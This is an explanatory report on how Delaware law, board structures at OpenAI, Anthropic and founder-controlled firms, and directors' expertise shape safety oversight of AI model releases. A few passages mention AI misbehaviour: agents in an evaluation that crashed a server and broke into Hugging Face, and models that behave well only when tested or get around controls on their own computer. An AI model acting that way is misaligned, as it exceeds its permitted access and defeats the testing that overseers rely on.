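# How board composition and director experience affect safety oversight at AI developers

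## What a board of directors does and what the law asks of it

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company. Managers run the company from day to day under a chief executive, whom the board chooses. The board follows the managers' work and can replace them. At most companies, its purpose is to protect shareholders, who cannot themselves watch how managers spend their capital. Directors of a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) also have to worry about how much testing a model gets before release, because the managers who decide this gain from releasing it early. The directors may be the only people in the company who can overrule those managers. Whether they would recognize when to do so, and be willing to, depends a good deal on who they are and what they have done before.

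American companies choose which state's corporate law governs them. Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells OpenAI's models, both chose Delaware, as many large companies do, so this discussion starts with Delaware's rules.

### What directors can do

Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs how others manage it, unless the charter (the company's founding document) provides otherwise. Boards of large companies nearly always direct others. Shareholders cannot give instructions themselves, because power over management lies with the board, according to H2O's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a note in an online law casebook.

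Section 141 does not set a number of meetings. Directors of a large company commonly meet once a quarter or a little more often, and most have other jobs, so they learn about the company between meetings mostly from what its managers send them. A majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present carries a vote, unless the company's own rules require more. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can decide. Directors can also act in writing without meeting, but only if all of them consent, so a single director can block a written decision.

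Boards delegate much of their detailed work to committees. Under the Delaware Code, a board may set up a committee of one or more directors and give it nearly all of the board's powers, though a committee cannot change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or approve actions that require a shareholder vote. A "safety committee" can therefore be anything from a discussion group to a body that can block a product. Outsiders can learn much more about its powers from the resolution or bylaw that set it up than from its name.

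Directors ask questions, give advice, and approve or refuse what managers bring to them. They can also send a proposal back for more work, which is how boards usually delay a decision. The law requires managers to bring fairly few decisions to the board. *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), a Delaware ruling, lists mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. The release of a new AI model is not on that list, but it comes before the directors if the company's rules require it or a director insists.

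Replacing the chief executive is a board's last resort, but a chief executive can also threaten to quit. In February 2016 the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, voted to remove the chief executive, Paul Kruse, as chairman of the board. According to a shareholder's complaint recounted in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), Kruse then threatened to resign, the directors voted again, and all but two of them chose to give him the chair back. The directors had the legal power to let him go but evidently did not feel able to use it.

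### Who sits on a board

An independent director is a board member who is not a manager and has no material tie to the company. The exact test varies by rule, and Delaware judges assess independence for each decision, so a director can be independent enough for one decision but not another. One of the two Blue Bell directors who voted against Kruse was W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief who had worked there for 28 years. The lower court took his vote as a sign of independence. Strine, writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, disagreed because the Kruse family had given Rankin his first job, promoted him, and led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. Rankin would have had to decide fairly whether to *sue* a Kruse, which is much harder than voting against one.

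A first-time director is serving on a company board for the first time. An experienced director who joins a new board already knows how boards work and only has to learn about the company. Tenure is the length of time a director has served on one board.

The law sets almost no requirements for directors' backgrounds or experience. Section 141 requires only that every director be a natural person (a human being), though a company may add other qualifications in its charter or bylaws. Judges do not punish inexperience either. Allen quoted a 1924 opinion by Judge Learned Hand about a passive director who, in Hand's view, was not well suited to the job by experience. Hand would not hold him liable for that. "Directors are not specialists like lawyers or doctors," he wrote, and the company suing the director had chosen him. On this reasoning, a board may lawfully have no member who understands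 how a language model works.

### The oversight duty

Directors have a legal duty of care and loyalty, called a fiduciary duty. They owe it to the corporation and its stockholders, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Care roughly means informing oneself and thinking before deciding. H2O's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* summarizes loyalty as acting in good faith and in the reasonable belief that one's actions serve the company's best interests.

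Both ideas are easiest to apply when directors have made a decision, and harder to apply when they made none because nobody told them anything was wrong. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that, without some cause for suspicion, directors need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing.

Allen narrowed that answer in 1996. Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches, had paid roughly $250 million after a federal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients. Shareholders sued the directors for letting it happen. Allen thought the directors had very probably breached no duty, and he approved a settlement that cost them no money and consisted largely of compliance promises, including a new board committee that would meet at least four times a year. Under his account of the duty, which has lasted, directors must try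 in good faith to make sure that the company has a reporting system designed to bring them timely and accurate information. They face liability only for a "sustained or systematic failure" to exercise oversight.

Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, confirmed this for the Delaware Supreme Court and set out two ways to breach the duty:

- The directors utterly fail to put any reporting system or controls in place.
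- They have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so cut themselves off from news of risks that need their attention.

In either case the person suing must show that the directors *knew* they were not doing their job. In *Stone*, the bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. But a board committee had overseen the bank's anti-money-laundering programme every quarter, and the responsible officer had briefed the full board each year for five years. The court upheld the dismissal of the case because the controls, although they had worked badly, did exist and the directors had paid attention to them.

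Blue Bell's directors could show much less evidence of oversight. In early 2015 listeria in the company's ice cream killed three people, and Blue Bell recalled everything it made. Inspectors had been finding dirty conditions in its plants since 2009. The company itself recorded five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. According to the complaint, none of these results reached the board. The minutes for 2014 mention sanitation once, when an executive told the directors in September that an outside audit had gone well. When the board met on February 19, 2015, it did not discuss listeria, although the company had learned six days earlier that Texas officials had found it in Blue Bell products. The first recall began four days after the meeting.

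Strine found no structure for overseeing food safety. No committee covered it, the board set aside no regular time for it, and no rule required managers to pass safety reports to the board. He wrote that food safety was "mission critical" at a company that sold essentially one product, and that directors who don't try to stay informed about such a risk have not made the good-faith effort the duty requires.

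The directors argued that Blue Bell had followed food-safety regulations, with manuals, audits and government inspections. Strine answered that this was evidence of what managers did, not of what the board did. The directors also argued that managers had regularly reported to the board on "operational issues". Strine replied that managers discuss operations at practically every board meeting of every company, and that the duty would be a "chimera" if that were enough to meet it. Lawyers writing on JD Supra emphasized that Blue Bell's managers could choose whether their reports to the board covered food safety at all.

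The court decided only that the shareholder's claim could go forward. The case had not gone to trial, so the court had to draw every fair inference in his favour. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), a law firm's commentary, found no "sea change" in the ruling. Still, the ruling gave plaintiffs a pattern to follow, and a Delaware court later let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors.

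Bafus, Bell and Grasso, in *AI in the Boardroom*, advise directors that the oversight duty covers AI wherever it is a mission-critical risk to the business. This is lawyers' guidance for companies in general, not a court's holding. AI seems to meet that condition at a frontier developer, since the model is the product. But Strine wrote about central *compliance* risks, and Allen about losses from breaking legal standards. A model can be dangerous even if releasing it breaks no law, and it is unclear how far the oversight duty reaches in that case.

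### Why directors rarely pay

Shareholders who bring such a claim sue in the company's name, and the board normally decides whether the company sues. They must therefore ask the board first or show that asking would be futile because too many directors are conflicted. H2O's *Shareholder Litigation* notes that plaintiffs very rarely ask, since Delaware courts treat the request as an admission that the board is impartial. In the Blue Bell case, the shareholder had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of the fifteen votes. The lower court accepted that he had done so for seven, and Rankin's vote was the eighth he needed.

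A plaintiff must also show bad faith. A Delaware company may put a clause in its charter that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but the clause cannot cover bad faith, which Holland placed under the duty of loyalty. Where a company has such a clause, a plaintiff cannot get damages by showing that directors were careless, even grossly so. He has to show that they knew they had a duty and disregarded it, and directors who hold quarterly reviews and keep minutes leave little evidence of that.

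Courts also judge directors by how they made a decision. Allen wrote that even if a judge thinks the decision "stupid" or "egregious", the directors are not liable if they followed a rational process or acted in good faith to advance the company's interests. Section 141 also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers. Strine himself listed oversight claims that courts had dismissed, including one against General Motors' directors after customers had died. GM had a system for reporting risks to its board, and the plaintiffs argued that it should have had a better one.

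Allen defended this leniency by arguing that qualified people would be more willing to serve as directors if a bad outcome did not ruin them, and that investors who spread their money over many companies want each company to take risks. The argument about investors seems much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, who did not choose the risk and cannot spread it across a portfolio. Oversight suits are not meant to compensate outsiders, since any money recovered goes to the company. Under current law, a board could read a frank report on a dangerous model, debate it carefully, vote for a release that breaks no law, and have little to fear from an oversight suit.

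### What a public benefit corporation changes

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Delaware has allowed them since August 1, 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. The ordinary rules still apply, including the oversight duty.

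The main advantage of a PBC is that its directors can defend giving up revenue to delay a release as part of their job, without having to argue that caution will eventually benefit shareholders. But the statute does little to make them delay. A decision about how to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests satisfies their duty if it is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. If directors have no conflict of interest, getting the balance wrong does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict.

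Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people who are supposed to benefit, so someone harmed by a model cannot sue over how directors strike the balance, though they may have other claims. Only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue, which in a private company worth $100 billion means a $2 billion stake. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so going public would let many more shareholders sue. The company must also report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the public sees the report only if the company publishes it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added their own arrangements to what the statute requires.

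### From appointment to dismissal

The law therefore leaves safety oversight largely to the directors and the company's own rules. Several conditions must be met in turn for directors to stop an unsafe release. Whoever appoints the directors must choose people willing to refuse a chief executive. Those directors must know enough about the technology to recognise a serious problem, or learn it soon after joining, and any who have never sat on a board must also learn how one works. The relevant facts must reach them in time, and a director who sees the problem must speak up. The board or its committee needs the authority to halt the release. If the chief executive goes ahead anyway, the directors must be able to dismiss him without losing their own seats.

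Suppose a developer gets nearly all of this right. Its safety committee has three independent directors, including a former security researcher who has served on the board for four years and often asks awkward questions. The committee can block any release, and shareholders cannot easily remove its members. Nine days before a launch, company testers find that the new model will help users break into industrial control systems if they split the request into small steps. The testers tell the head of product, who believes a filter will fix the problem. The summary he sends the committee gives the average result across all the tests, which is good. The former researcher would have understood the finding at once, but she never sees it, and the committee approves the release in forty minutes.

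The directors probably have not breached the oversight duty either. They had a reporting system and used it, relied in good faith on an officer's report, and saw nothing that looked like a warning.

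## Who appoints and removes the directors of AI developers

A director who votes to delay a model's release keeps her seat only as long as the people who control that seat want her there. Under the default rule in section 141 of the Delaware Code, whoever holds a majority of a company's votes can remove a director with or without cause. If the charter reserves some seats for one class of stock, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. "Cause" means something like fraud or serious neglect, so voting to postpone a launch would not count. To judge how secure a director's position is, an outsider needs to know which shares elect her and who votes them.

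Frontier AI developers differ widely in who chooses their directors. As of December 2026, a nonprofit appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake elect most of the board, and the founders dominate the vote for the rest. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, founders have enough voting power to elect every director.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its two boards

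The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC through a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the power to appoint directors. The Foundation also owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, but its control does not depend on the size of that stake.

The arrangement dates from October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a PBC, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, were in a position to object. They let the restructuring go ahead on conditions, which California put in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement of no objection. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, counts 20 concessions and goes through them clause by clause. Several concern control of the board:

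- The Foundation has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell or merge material assets, issue more Class N shares, or create any other stock that votes for directors.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, or a cut in its own Class N rights.
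- Independent directors must make up a majority of the PBC's board.
- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors had to sit on the Foundation's board only. One of them is the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a model's release.

The coalition's summary describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. Someone else might therefore also be able to remove directors, though the coalition does not name anyone. The Foundation can also consent to weaken its own position if it gives notice first. This may soon matter because OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. The coalition has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers after the listing.

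The agreements also changed what the directors may consider. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter requires them to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If a three-month delay for safety reasons would cost investors $3 billion, OpenAI's directors must ignore that loss, although directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh it.

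The rule is probably weaker than it looks. It excludes stockholders' financial interests, but a director could still argue that the mission itself needs the revenue, since a poorer OpenAI could do less safety research or might lose its lead to a less careful rival. OpenAI has also not explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security decisions. On July 4, 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation crashed one of the company's internal servers. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on July 7, and within days its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Someone at OpenAI may well have seen the restart as routine engineering, but the coalition treats it as a safety decision, for which only the mission should have counted.

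The two boards consist mostly of the same people. A year after the agreements, *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site, counted 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the PBC's. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC and has the right to observe the PBC board's meetings but not to vote, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano joined on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation director who isn't on the PBC's board. Just before his appointment, Not For Private Gain found that Kolter was the only one. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, sit on both boards.

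Most of the Foundation's directors are therefore reviewing their own decisions when they review what the PBC's board has done. The agreements deal with this mainly through training. Directors who sit on both boards must take a yearly course on their two sets of duties, taught by the PBC's compliance chief and outside lawyers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The coalition took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have lost sight of the Foundation's oversight role. That may be a little unfair, because Taylor had been asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers. His description was still odd, because the nonprofit has a committee that can halt a release.

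### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26, 2026 and amended it on November 2, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, after an $81.3 billion offering that CBS News called a record in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock, of which the public can buy one.

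| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other shareholders, including the founders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors, who form a majority of the board | No |
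| F (a single share) | A company that the seven co-founders organized, the "Founder LLC" | General matters, including the election of the other directors, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and the holders of Class F and Class A stock elect the other three, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on a draft of the prospectus. Those three are to be the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board; and one person whom Anthropic had not yet named.

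Public shareholders cannot outvote a united Founder LLC on those three seats. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the general vote. The Class A shares carry the other 49.9%, and the founders own some of those too. Issuing more Class A stock does not dilute their control. The founders together own about 10% of the company, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

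The trust is meant to have five members. Press reports on the filing name three of them: Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic describes the trustees in its prospectus as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

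Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect a majority of its board. Such companies may skip some of the exchange's requirements, including a nominating and governance committee of independent directors. Anthropic uses the exemption only for that committee, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that it does so to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Nominating committees normally propose candidates for the board, so a senior manager whose brother is the chief executive now has a part in that work, though the trust still has the final vote on the four directors it elects.

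The founders' share can end. A founder can lose membership of the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for cause. If fewer than three members remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. The founders' successors may count toward the three, according to The Straits Times, so the arrangement could outlast most of the founders' careers.

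After that the board becomes staggered. Its members will be divided into three groups of similar size, and each year one group will come up for election to a three-year term. On a board of seven, no single election could replace more than three directors. Delaware law also lets shareholders remove members of a staggered board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. Companies once used staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have given them up this century because such boards make directors less responsive to shareholders.

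#### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's majority on the board depends on the consent of the people the trust is supposed to check.

The prospectus's cover page does not settle whether there is a joint power over the trust. Anthropic says there that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, which implies exceptions, but it lists none. Employees' Class E stock votes on "certain limited matters", which the cover does not list either, and that stock disappears when the founders' share does. Both details are consistent with a joint power, but also with other arrangements. Such a power would not be entirely new at Anthropic. Before the listing, large enough majorities of its stockholders could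 change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, though the company did not disclose how large they had to be.

Mowshowitz also called one of the Class T seats "trickier" than the others. The board is split four to three, so the trust would lose sole control of the majority if it shared control of even one of its four seats. His claim about an override is therefore plausible but not established. It is best to assume that the trust normally controls the board, with exceptions whose extent is unknown.

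### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, as Mark Zuckerberg alone does at Meta. Both companies issued their founders shares with ten votes each and sold shares with one vote or none to the public. If every other share carries one vote, a holder of ten-vote shares needs just over 9% of all shares to win any vote. SpaceX listed in June 2026, and The Straits Times reported that its offering concentrated power with Elon Musk, the chief executive.

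Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compared Anthropic's structure to those of Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies and the New York Times. The comparison with Zuckerberg and Musk fits the Class F share, which lets Anthropic's founders outvote everyone else with a small part of the equity. But the founders have to agree among themselves first, and on the face of the filing their votes fill only three of the seven board seats. The New York Times is more similar to Anthropic's trust, since a family trust holds most of a special class of the newspaper's stock that elects the majority of its board.

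Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trustees. Their boards are also responsible for much more than AI models. The directors who could stop a release at Google also oversee search and advertising, and those at SpaceX also oversee rockets.

### When directors want a delay and the chief executive does not

Suppose a developer's testers find something alarming two weeks before a launch. A bare majority of the directors wants to hold the model back for three months, but the chief executive wants to release it on time. At any of these companies, the directors can order the delay and dismiss the chief executive if he ignores them, but the companies differ in what he can do to the directors afterwards.

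At OpenAI Group PBC the vote would be five to four, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, among the four. The five can dismiss him as chief executive. To get rid of them, he would have to win over the Foundation's board, where a majority is six of eleven. His side has four votes there and the other side has five, so Kolter and Christiano would decide the matter. If they joined Altman's four, the Foundation could replace the directors who wanted the delay. If they joined the five, it could remove the four. (This assumes that the count of eleven is right, that a simple majority decides, and that nobody steps aside because of a conflict of interest.)

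The same arithmetic applies when the PBC's board votes five to four to release a model that the minority thinks unsafe. When Kolter was the only Foundation-only director, he and the minority would have had five votes of ten, which is a tie. With Christiano, they have six of eleven and could replace the majority. Christiano's seat therefore lets the Foundation reverse a five-to-four decision by the PBC's board, but not a six-to-three decision, because the three dissenters and the two Foundation-only directors have only five votes. In an emergency, the SSC's power to halt a release would probably matter more, since replacing directors takes time.

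Suppose the four directors elected by Anthropic's trust want the delay and the other three do not. The four could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but he would stay on the board, because the trust did not elect him and any four founders can keep re-electing him. The founders could not remove the four directors with their ordinary votes, so Amodei would have to persuade the trustees to do it. If the trustees decide by simple majority, three of them could replace all four directors, who are a majority of the board.

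Stopping the release is harder if one of the trust's directors sides with Amodei, because the vote is then four to three for release. The trustees may think this reckless, but they cannot give orders to managers or dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they have power only through the membership of the board. They would have to learn of the problem, find and install a new director, and have the board vote again, all within two weeks.

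If Mowshowitz is right about the override, the founders could respond by appealing to the staff. Employees who own stock may lose money from a delay, and in 2023 most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Altman. Giving employees a vote over the trust might therefore help a popular chief executive more than it helps the directors, though employees can also be the first to object to an unsafe release.

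At Meta, Zuckerberg could overturn the delay even if every other director wanted it. The directors can dismiss him, but he can then use his votes to elect a new board, which can reinstate him. The delay would last only until then, and few directors would challenge him knowing this. The directors of SpaceX are in much the same position with Musk. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder and does not control the votes, so its directors could safely overrule or dismiss him as long as Page and Brin agreed. If the two founders backed Pichai, Alphabet's directors would be no better off than Meta's.

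### The case for keeping investors out

If a listed developer holds back its best model for three months and a competitor does not, its shares may fall, and shareholders with enough votes can replace the directors who agreed to the delay. Many of Anthropic's new shareholders will not have thought about its mission. The analytics firm Intropic estimates that index-tracking funds, which buy whatever an index contains, will buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

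Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". It says it has already made some, such as restricting access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at cybersecurity, and not building image and video generators so that it can use the computing power for research and safety. These examples come from the company itself and date from when it was still private, so they show what the founders were willing to give up but not whether the new structure will protect such choices.

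Anthropic told investors that the structure could also make an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relayed a CNBC report. This protection against a takeover matters especially for a company that worries about authoritarians gaining control of its models.

Founders may deserve this trust more than other managers do, because they understand the technology and usually stay longer than a hired chief executive. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. They have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity, which should make them less tempted to release a model for the money. Requiring four of the seven to agree also guards against one founder's bad judgment, unless all seven share it.

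Meta's record complicates the argument that protecting managers from investors makes a company safer, which holds only if the managers care more about safety than the investors do. For years shareholder activists tried to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings. The company resisted them, and its founder, who had most of the votes, could ignore them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Nobody can know whether a board that answered to ordinary shareholders would have listened to the activists.

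Suppliers have no vote on directors, but a company's obligations to them can also make a long delay hard to afford. Anthropic's amended prospectus reported $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Many of its cloud contracts cannot be cancelled and require payment "regardless of actual usage".

### Criticisms

The most common complaint about OpenAI is that nine people sit on both the Foundation's board and the PBC's board. They are supposed to put the mission first on the Foundation's board, but on the PBC's board they also weigh investors' interests on matters other than safety. *OpenAI Report Card* describes this as a built-in conflict of interest and Christiano's appointment as the bare minimum. Directors who sit on both boards know the business far better than outsiders who meet a few times a year, which may be a good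 reason for some overlap. But it is a weak reason for an overlap of nine out of eleven, particularly as the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the PBC.

Some conflict would remain with more separation, because the Foundation funds its charitable work from its stake in the PBC. Even Kolter and Christiano serve an organisation that can give away less if the company does badly. Anthropic's trust avoids this conflict because its Class T stock has no economic rights.

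Anthropic's trustees pick their own successors, so a group that had become too friendly with the founders, or had lost interest, could go on choosing people like themselves. None of the three trustees whom the press named made a career in AI research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. His criticism has some force, because although trustees do not need to evaluate models themselves, they do need to recognise which board candidates could do so and whether those candidates would stand up to Amodei.

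The public has little say in any of these arrangements, though it has the most at OpenAI, where two elected attorneys general are parties to the restructuring and can hold the company to its promises. California's attorney general is already investigating the Hugging Face incident. But outsiders can check very little themselves. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, or the agreement under which the PBC supplies the Foundation with staff and money. As of September 2026, it had not published its first annual report on the mission, which was due soon after.

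Anthropic's trustees do not answer to voters, and no public official chose them. Going public made it somewhat easier for shareholders to sue the directors over their public benefit duties, because the company now falls under the lower stock ownership threshold for listed public benefit corporations. Shareholders need $2 million of stock to bring such a suit, or about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price of $97.17.

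## What directors' backgrounds and independence change

Whoever controls a board seat can punish a director for delaying a release. But she must first notice that the release needs delaying and be willing to say so, and that depends more on her background and her ties. When a company calls a new director "independent and highly qualified", it may mean any of four things:

- She is formally independent, as the rules define it.
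- She is socially independent of the chief executive, who is not her friend, mentor or benefactor.
- She knows the industry, including how companies like this one build products, make money and present their results.
- She knows the specific hazard. At an AI developer, she might know that a model can behave well only when it detects that someone is testing it.

A director who looks independent may not be, and one who knows the AI business may not understand its safety risks. The lower court considered W.J. Rankin of Blue Bell independent, but Strine disagreed after looking at what Rankin owed the Kruse family. A former cloud-computing executive may know the AI business well but not know how a model could help someone make a pathogen, while a virologist may understand that risk but not the business.

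Regulators have pushed hardest for formal independence, the easiest of the four to check, but it seems to do little by itself. In a study of bank governance in the financial crisis, Adams (2011) found that American banks that took bailout money had more independent boards than those that did not, which she called her "most surprising result". Bank size could explain this without independence having done harm, because large banks may have been more likely both to recruit outsiders and to need or accept the money.

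### Industry experience and closer monitoring

Some of the most detailed evidence on directors' industry knowledge comes from company accounts. In *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015) tested two opposing ideas about directors who have worked in the industry. Such a director may be an "expert monitor" who can tell when a manager's explanation makes no sense, or a "compromised monitor" who shares friends with the managers, has met them at trade shows for years, and sympathises with their difficulties.

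The researchers followed 445 large American companies in the S&P 500 between 2000 and 2007, excluding financial firms and utilities. They counted an independent director as an industry expert if she had previously been a director or executive at another firm in the same broad industry. About a quarter of independent directors qualified.

The researchers mainly studied how much managers manipulated reported profits. Profit depends partly on accruals, the accounting entries that make it differ from cash flow, and managers have some discretion over these. The researchers estimated what each company's accruals should have been and treated any unexplained difference, up or down, as a sign of manipulation. They also used the F-score, which predicts serious misstatements from a company's financial data, and a record of companies that later had to correct deliberate misstatements.

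They then compared audit committees, which oversee the accounts, by the share of their independent members who were industry experts. A quarter of the committees had none, and the top quarter had at least 40%, which is two people on a committee of five.

| Measure | Average | Estimated change when the share rises from 0 to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained accruals, as a share of assets | 5.0% | Down 1.3 percentage points |
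| F-score | 1.022 | Down 0.068 |
| Chance of a deliberate misstatement in a given year | 8.4% | Down 1.6 percentage points |

The change in accruals is about a quarter of the average, which is a lot for two committee members. The result on deliberate misstatements is less certain because it was significant only at the 10% level and came from comparing companies within an industry rather than each company with itself over time. The researchers also found no significant link between industry experts and three other ways of making results look better: beating analysts' forecasts, smoothing profits, and changing real spending to hit a target.

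Experts on the board made no significant difference to the accruals unless they sat on the committee that did the work. This suggests that an AI developer gains little from a safety expert who sits on its pay committee and sees only a summary of the safety results.

Wang and colleagues also found that pay committees with more industry experts gave chief executives less excess pay, and that boards with more of these experts were quicker to replace a chief executive when the company did badly. On balance, the experts in this sample were stricter than other independent directors, despite any friendships they had in the industry.

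General financial training made no detectable difference to any of the three measures in the table. Most of the audit committees were already entirely independent, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of formal independence.

#### Which experience counted

Only experience from the previous ten years was associated with smaller unexplained accruals, but both recent and older experience were associated with better F-scores. The paper also reports a benefit from experience as an executive but not from experience only as an outside director. However, the two estimates (-0.036 and -0.024) are close, and the second is imprecise. The accruals results also give little support to the claim that experts matter most where the chief executive's pay gives him a reason to inflate profits. The estimates were nearly identical at those companies (-0.036) and the others (-0.035), although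 only the first was statistically significant.

The gap between industries was wider. The estimate was -0.046 in industries where companies resembled one another and -0.020 where they did not, which makes sense if experience at one firm is most useful at a similar one.

#### How far this carries over to AI

An AI developer's managers can make a model look safer than it is by choosing which tests to run and how to average the results, much as managers elsewhere can overstate profits. The study is therefore relevant, but only by analogy. A committee that reviews model safety has much less to check results against than an audit committee, which has accounting standards, an outside auditor, and dozens of similar companies for comparison.

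The study's definition of an expert also fits AI badly. Anthropic's prospectus gives its industry code as 7372, for packaged software, but Wang and colleagues used only the first two digits of such codes, and group 73 also includes advertising agencies and staffing firms. By that standard, Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and an Anthropic director, is an industry expert because he used to sit on Microsoft's board. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, knows far more than Hastings about how an AI model might deceive its testers. But he probably doesn't count as an expert, because he did that work at OpenAI itself and then founded a nonprofit research group.

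### When expertise leads to more risk

By contrast, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk in the years before the 2008 crisis. This held whether risk was measured from the banks' balance sheets or their share prices. These banks did slightly better than others before the crisis and considerably worse during it. The researchers concluded that the pattern did not arise because powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve anything.

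The two findings can both be true, because expertise helps a director pursue whatever goal the board has. An audit committee's goal is accurate accounts, and its members tend to lose seats on other boards when a company they oversee misstates its profits. Directors who understand the industry are better at ensuring the accounts are accurate. The goal of a bank's board before 2008 was returns for shareholders, who would collect the gains from risky lending while deposit insurers and taxpayers bore part of the losses. A director who understood mortgage securities could see how much more the bank could earn by buying them, while a less expert colleague might have hesitated because she didn't understand them.

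The same could happen at an AI developer. Suppose testers report that a new model can sometimes get around the controls on its own computer. A director with a background in AI might recognise this as an early sign of something serious and ask for another month of tests. Or she might point out that the test gave the model unusually broad permissions, and suggest narrower ones that would let the company release it on schedule. Both responses take expertise, but a board that wants to beat a competitor will find the second more helpful. This is why it matters that OpenAI requires directors to consider only the mission on safety issues.

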